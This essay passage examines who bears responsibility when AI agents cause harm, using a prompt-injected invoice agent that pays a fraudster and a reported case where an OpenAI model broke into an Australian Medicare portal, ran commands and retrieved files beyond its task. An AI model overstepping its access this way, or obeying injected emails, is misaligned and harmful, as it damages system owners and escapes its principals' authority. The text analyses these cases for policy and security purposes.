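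Criminal law leaves a larger gap, because carelessness is usually not enough for a conviction. A user who gives an agent his bank details and a vague goal does not thereby commit the fraud that follows. The Max Planck project's idea of punishing careless delegation would cover him. Such an offence would have to specify which precautions users must take, and a private person who sets up an agent at home will usually know far less about those precautions than the company that sold the agent.

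## Why dividing the parties into attackers and defenders misassigns responsibility

A law against careless delegation has to specify who must take which precautions. That is harder to work out if an investigation begins by sorting everyone into attackers and defenders. Security engineers often do this when they write a threat model, which describes what a system has to withstand and from whom. The division is useful for designing a system, but Hardy also asked who was to blame for the lost billing file, and the division is a poor guide to that.

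### The argument and its premises

The argument against using the framing to assign responsibility has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A two-sided framing gives each party one label, attacker or defender.
2. A single act by an intermediary can serve both its principal and a third party whose interests conflict with the principal's.
3. Causing a harm, being blameworthy for it, having a duty to prevent it and owing compensation for it are different things, and a party can have some of them without the others.
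4. Therefore one label per party cannot settle all four.

A clerk who issues a permit because of a forged letter follows his employer's procedure and serves the forger with the same act. Neither "attacker" nor "defender" describes him well, because he does the damage by doing what his employer asked.

The four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. Suppose a garage services a van badly, the brakes fail, and the driver hits a parked car. The driver caused the damage but is not to blame, because he had no warning. The garage is to blame because it had a duty to do the work properly and failed. The van's insurer owes the car's owner money, although it did nothing wrong and had no part in the collision.

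Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible sets of answers, but two labels can distinguish only two. If three parties to an incident have three different sets of answers, at least two of them must share a label, and that label cannot be used to infer the right answers for both. This would be true even if every party plainly belonged to one side. Intermediaries add a separate problem because sometimes neither label fits them.

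Adding a label such as "negligent defender" to the division between attackers and defenders would help, but the division would then no longer have two sides.

### Responsibility for the invoice payment

The invoice agent example involves enough parties to test the argument. The user asked only for a summary, but the agent paid a stranger because of an email. Suppose the user owns a small business, a separate company deployed the agent for her, and the money came from her account.

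| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the purpose? | The user wanted a summary, and the email's author wanted a payment |
| Who granted the authority? | The user allowed reading, and the deployer gave the sub-agent a credential for payments |
| Who acted? | The orchestrator passed on the request, the sub-agent ordered the payment, and the payment service made it |
| Who knew what? | The email's author knew it was theft. The deployer knew that strangers could write to the inbox and that the agents could make payments. The user knew only what she had asked for |
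| Who was harmed? | The user |

Surapani and colleagues arrange the legitimate parties in five layers of authority: the user, the deployer, the orchestrator, its sub-agents, and the tools and services they call. They say the deployer supplies the credentials and assumes operational responsibility. This arrangement is more useful than a division into attackers and defenders because an investigator can see at which layer the authority grew. However, the email's author has no layer of his own. He gets in through the inbox, which is in the bottom layer because the agent may read it. The layers show who could properly have authorised the payment, but not who should bear the loss.

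For that, each party needs four separate answers:

| Party | Caused the loss | To blame | Had a duty to prevent it | Owes compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email's author | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not attempting the fraud | Yes, for all of it |
| Deployer | Yes, by connecting the payment tool | If it left out a cheap and obvious check | Yes | If it failed in its duty |
| Orchestrator and sub-agent | Yes | No | No | No |
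| Payment service | Yes | Not unless it ignored a warning sign | Only under its own rules and the law on payments | Depends on the same rules |
| User | Yes, by starting the task | No | No, beyond reporting the loss promptly | No, others owe it to her |

Every party, including the victim, caused the loss in the sense that it would not have happened without them, so causation alone is a poor guide to blame.

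Whether the deployer is to blame depends on facts that the labels "attacker" and "defender" leave out. It is to blame if it let the sub-agent pay anyone when it could easily have checked payees against an approved list. It may not be if it kept such a list and a fraudster deceived the person who approves new suppliers.

The table lists no duty for the agents because nobody could enforce one against them. A deployer can require its agent to refuse suspicious payments, but the deployer is responsible for making sure it does.

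Compensation also differs from blame because it has a fixed total. If $9,000 left the user's account, she should recover $9,000 and no more, so anything the deployer pays reduces what she can still claim from the fraudster. But blaming the deployer for carelessness does not reduce the fraudster's blame, or vice versa.

### Blaming the agent, or only the outsider

An investigator who labels the agent as the attacker will probably shut it down and replace it. Shutting it down is sensible while money is still leaving the account. But the replacement will read the same inbox and have the same access to the payment tool, so another malicious email may succeed too. If the investigator also deletes the old agent's records, the best evidence of what steered it is lost.

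Treating a human intermediary as an attacker is unjust as well as ineffective. A worker who unwittingly confirmed a building's opening hours for a burglar may be the only person who has the burglar's messages. If the police treat everyone involved as an accomplice, he has good reason to delete those messages. He could also end up in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame because he is the easiest person to find.

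Blaming only the outside attacker is harder to recognise as a mistake, because the email's author did commit fraud and the police should look for him. But an incident report that ends there leaves the same route open to the next fraudster, because it doesn't examine why a request for a summary could lead to a payment, who decided to allow this, or whether per-call authorisation would have blocked the payment.

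A report that divides the parties into attackers and defenders would leave out much of what Cline could have done to prevent its unauthorised release. A third party published the release, and Cline could do little about that person's intentions, but it could do a great deal about an agent that ran commands while reading text written by strangers, and about a security report that it had left unaddressed for 39 days.

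### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI's account, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), involves no outside attacker. The company had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

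When the model had trouble finding the figure, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance programme Medicare, runs this portal to provide aggregate figures. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

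Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of earlier activity |
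| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

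TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and that the email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI therefore took about a month after the discovery to tell Services Australia. Services Australia and its minister took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

OpenAI has admitted most of what an investigator would want to establish. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and that the company handled its response badly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company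 had waited to understand more of the facts.

The first notice was inaccurate despite the wait. The 10 September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the 28 September statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, which would support Kwon's lesson that it is better to give notice early, even with partial information.

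The agent was not a confused deputy, because it had no legitimate authority over the portal to misuse. The portal's server fits the term better. According to OpenAI's email, the model could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The server had authority over its own files and used it for a party that had none. (This is also the kind of case behind MITRE's worry, since almost any server that someone breaks into would fit the same description.)

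In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats security controls to gain more access, from authority failures, in which it uses access it already has to act far beyond its task. Both can happen without an outsider. Bhushan designs authorisation systems for companies, so he has a professional interest in authority failures, but the distinction is useful. The Medicare case seems to involve both, because the agent used the internet access OpenAI had given it and then got around the portal's controls.

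### Who was responsible for the Medicare breach

OpenAI fits neither role. Calling it an attacker suggests that it meant to break in, but it can be held responsible even if it didn't. Calling it a defender fits the tone of its email, which reported a "security vulnerability" much as an independent researcher might, though it did disclose that an OpenAI model had used the flaw. But a company whose model has already exploited a flaw owes the owner considerably more than the warning a researcher would owe for finding it, starting with a call to someone who can act on it.

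The four questions are easier to answer here than in the invoice case. OpenAI made the model, connected it to the internet and set its task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. OpenAI caused the breach, together with the flaw in the portal. It also had the main duty to prevent the breach, because it had chosen to run a model with reduced safeguards on the live internet.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Adding a control afterwards suggests that it was feasible, though not that leaving it out was careless. Live Science points out that an agent researching public information may not need unrestricted internet access. There is a reasonable case for blaming OpenAI for the missing safeguards, and a stronger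 one for blaming it for the late notice, because by August it knew what had happened.

Services Australia was the victim, but it also had a duty to secure its portal. The portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its systems failed to detect the breach. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Weak security does not excuse the intrusion, but an agency that sees itself only as a defender may overlook its own weaknesses, and the next intruder could be malicious.

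OpenAI may owe little compensation even if its carelessness was serious. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the obvious costs are the investigation and the loss of the portal. If the same agent, with the same safeguards missing, had deleted something important, OpenAI might owe far more for the same degree of carelessness.

Nobody has charged OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also says that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of a formal report doesn't establish that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges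 because it had not technically broken the law.

In November his government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A prosecutor would need to show only that the company had a duty and failed to meet it, not that it was on the attacker's side. The proposal covers developers, so it would apply to OpenAI but might not apply to the deployer that connected the invoice agent to a payment tool.

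The review also recommended mandatory reporting of such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a legal requirement.

### Worst-case models

A security engineer could object that all this misunderstands what threat models are for. They provide guarantees, and a guarantee has to hold whatever a faulty component does. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) is the classic example. It asks how computers can agree on a decision when some of them may do anything at all, including telling different lies to different machines. If the messages carry no signatures, agreement in spite of f such computers requires a total of at least

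3f + 1

A group of four computers can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of seven can tolerate two. The proof covers the worst a faulty computer could do, so it does not matter whether the computer has a broken memory chip or an attacker controls it. Addressing blame would make the proof longer without making anybody safer.

This objection is right about the framing's technical purpose. ScopeGate, the check that blocked an attempt to redirect a shop's payouts, works partly because it treats a misled model's request exactly like a malicious one. An engineer who made allowances for the model's good intentions would build a weaker check. During an incident, an operator should also cut off a compromised agent first and consider its situation later.

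Engineers label parties as attackers or defenders to analyze a system's security, and the mistake is to use those labels to assign blame. A proof that a system survives one hostile component is not enough for a court to decide whether the deployer should have used four computers instead of one, or who should pay when it used only one. Few people would defend the two-sided framing as a theory of blame, but investigators apply it out of habit when they start from a threat model and stop once they have found the component that misbehaved.

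### Whether more roles create more excuses

A more worrying objection is that distinguishing more roles lets everyone blame someone else. The deployer can blame the developer, the developer can blame the user's instructions, and the user can say she only wanted a summary. With two sides, someone is at least labeled the attacker. In Bartling and Fischbacher's blame experiments, players escaped most of their punishment by handing a decision to someone else, which suggests that the danger is real.

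Splitting responsibility can also weaken precautions. In a hypothetical case, five companies run parts of a payment agent, and a fraud is certain to cost them $100,000 in total unless one of them spends $30,000 to add a fraud check. Adding the check would save the group $70,000. But if the companies share any loss equally, each stands to lose only $20,000, so none would save money by paying for the check alone. All five may wait for another to add it, allowing the fraud to succeed.

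Given this objection, somebody has to do more than list roles and must assign each duty to a particular party before anything goes wrong, for example by stating in a contract that the deployer checks payees. If the deployer in the example had to bear the whole $100,000, it would buy the check. The law can also let the victim claim the full amount from any one company that failed in its duty, so that the victim does not have to wait while the companies argue over how to divide the cost.

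Dividing the parties into attackers and defenders doesn't prevent a responsible party from avoiding blame. If the attacker is anonymous, the blame falls on someone nobody can hold accountable. The Medicare case has no human attacker, so a company in OpenAI's position could describe its agent as the attacker and itself as another defender.

Surapani and colleagues would require each consequential action to be traceable to a human principal, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Traceability in particular makes excuses harder to sustain, because a company that blames its supplier would have to show where in the chain the supplier went wrong.

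### Mutual suspicion and self-interest

Some older models do not sort the parties into two sides. Michael Schroeder's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility* (1972), concerns programs that have to work together without trusting each other. For example, a tax adviser may want to keep her program secret, and a customer may want to keep his accounts secret from her. The system has to protect each from the other while the program processes the accounts. Neither is the attacker, and the design doesn't depend on which one turns out to be dishonest.

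Mutual suspicion suits the invoice agent well. The payment service should not assume that the sub-agent's order is proper, and the sub-agent should not assume that the orchestrator's request came from the user. But mutual suspicion is a rule for designing systems and does not assign blame or costs. It also applies equally to everyone, even though a payment company has the resources to be suspicious of a small business and the owner of that business has little means of checking the company.

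*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a model with the three kinds of participant that BAR stands for: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the agreed rules even when they could gain by breaking them. Rational participants break the rules if they gain by it. Byzantine participants may do anything, whether because they are malicious or broken or because they want something the designers did not anticipate.

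The model is meant for services such as shared backup, in which people store copies of each other's files on their own computers. A member might save disk space by secretly deleting other people's copies. If many members do this, a guarantee that holds only for a limited number of faulty members fails. If the designers assume instead that everyone is rational, a single broken or malicious machine could cause trouble they did not plan for. The model therefore assumes a limited number of Byzantine (broken or malicious) members and allows the others to be selfish. The goal is to design rules that selfish members have no reason to break.

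The rational category is an improvement for AI agents because it describes the deployer who leaves out a check to save money. This deployer isn't trying to help a fraudster and will probably add the check if omitting it becomes expensive. Classifying him as an attacker or a defender doesn't suggest raising the cost of the omission.

The Byzantine category is less helpful. It groups a sub-agent misled by a stranger's email with the stranger who sent it, and with any program that crashed. The model also predicts how participants will behave, rather than assigning responsibility. A deployer who omits a check because he never thought of it is not rational in the model's sense, but he may owe the same compensation as one who calculated that the check wasn't worth doing.

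### Giving the duty to the cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a more direct way to assign the duty. He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party will then have a reason to take the precaution. This approach can assign responsibility without placing anyone on the attacker's side.

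Suppose that a fraud against an invoice agent would cost the user $50,000, and that without precautions the chance of one is 4% a year. The expected loss is

0.04 × $50,000 = $2,000 a year

The following precautions are available, with invented figures for one customer:

| Party and precaution | Yearly cost | Share of frauds stopped | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User glances at a monthly list of payments | $50 | 5% | $100 | +$50 |
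| User examines every payment before it goes out | $3,000 | 80% | $1,600 | −$1,400 |
| Deployer checks each payee against an approved list | $200 | 90% | $1,800 | +$1,600 |
| Developer trains the model to resist such emails | $500 | 50% | $1,000 | +$500 |
| Payment service delays first payments to new payees | $700 | 70% | $1,400 | +$700 |

The user's monthly glance is the cheapest item on the list but almost useless, so "cheapest" has to take account of how much harm a precaution prevents. The deployer's check has by far the largest net benefit and leaves an expected loss of only $200 a year. If the other precautions would stop the same shares of that remaining loss, none of them would be worth its cost. The deployer should therefore have the duty to make the check, and should compensate the user if it fails to do so.

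Which party could most easily have avoided the loss depends on the facts. If the user insists on switching off the approved list because it is inconvenient, it is the user. If the payment service already holds a reliable register of fraudulent accounts, its check may be easier to run than the deployer's.

Taken literally, though, the test gives the duty to the fraudster, who could prevent the harm most easily by not sending the email. He already has that duty and ignores it, so the test is useful only for choosing among parties who would act on the duty. Because that excludes the fraudster, the test cannot replace a judgement about blame. He is still to blame for the fraud, even if the deployer is best placed to prevent it.

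Responsibility for the Medicare breach is harder to assign. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. However, OpenAI could restrict its agents' internet access once, while every organisation with a website would have to find and fix its own flaws. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, which shows how many can be affected without a control at the source. But repairing a website also keeps out malicious intruders, whom no restriction at OpenAI would stop. It makes sense for both OpenAI and website owners to have duties, with OpenAI responsible for its own agents.

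### Where the test fails gig workers

The cheapest-preventer test can give badly wrong results when applied to people who take small jobs without knowing their purpose. For example, one of 1,000 errands that pay $10 each might be a step in a crime that will cost its victim $6,000, with a description that looks like all the others.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost | Expected harm avoided | Net benefit |
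|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker who knows which errand is harmful | Refuses it | $10 | $6,000 | +$5,990 |
| Workers who do not know | Refuse all 1,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Workers who do not know | Spend half an hour checking each one | $5,000 | $1,200 | −$3,800 |
| The marketplace | Compares requests across its accounts | $500 | $2,400 | +$1,900 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that workers' time is worth $10 an hour, that workers' checks would catch the harmful errand 20% of the time, and that the marketplace's checks would catch it 40% of the time. They exclude what honest requesters lose when workers refuse. Including those losses would make the second row worse.

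The worker did not know which errand was harmful, so he could only refuse errands like it or spend time on checks that would usually find nothing. An investigator looking back at the crime does know, so he is likely to think of the top row, where the worker seems able to save the victim $6,000 by giving up $10. The saving in that row also depends on nobody else accepting the errand after the worker refused.

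Even if workers could check as well as anyone, the test would favour giving them the duty because they are poorly paid. A half-hour check costs $5 when a worker on $10 an hour does it and $20 when a marketplace employee on $40 an hour does. The worker is also the person least able to pay the victim if he makes a mistake.

In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff partly addressed the problem of information by asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and then to act on the result. For errands like these, that party is usually the marketplace, which can also refuse to publish them. Their test still doesn't identify who can afford to bear a loss, so a legislature would have to decide that separately, for example by requiring marketplaces to insure against it.

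The test is much fairer to workers when the task itself contains a warning. Someone who agrees to receive a stranger's login codes can see the risk without half an hour of research, and refusing costs him the pay for one job.
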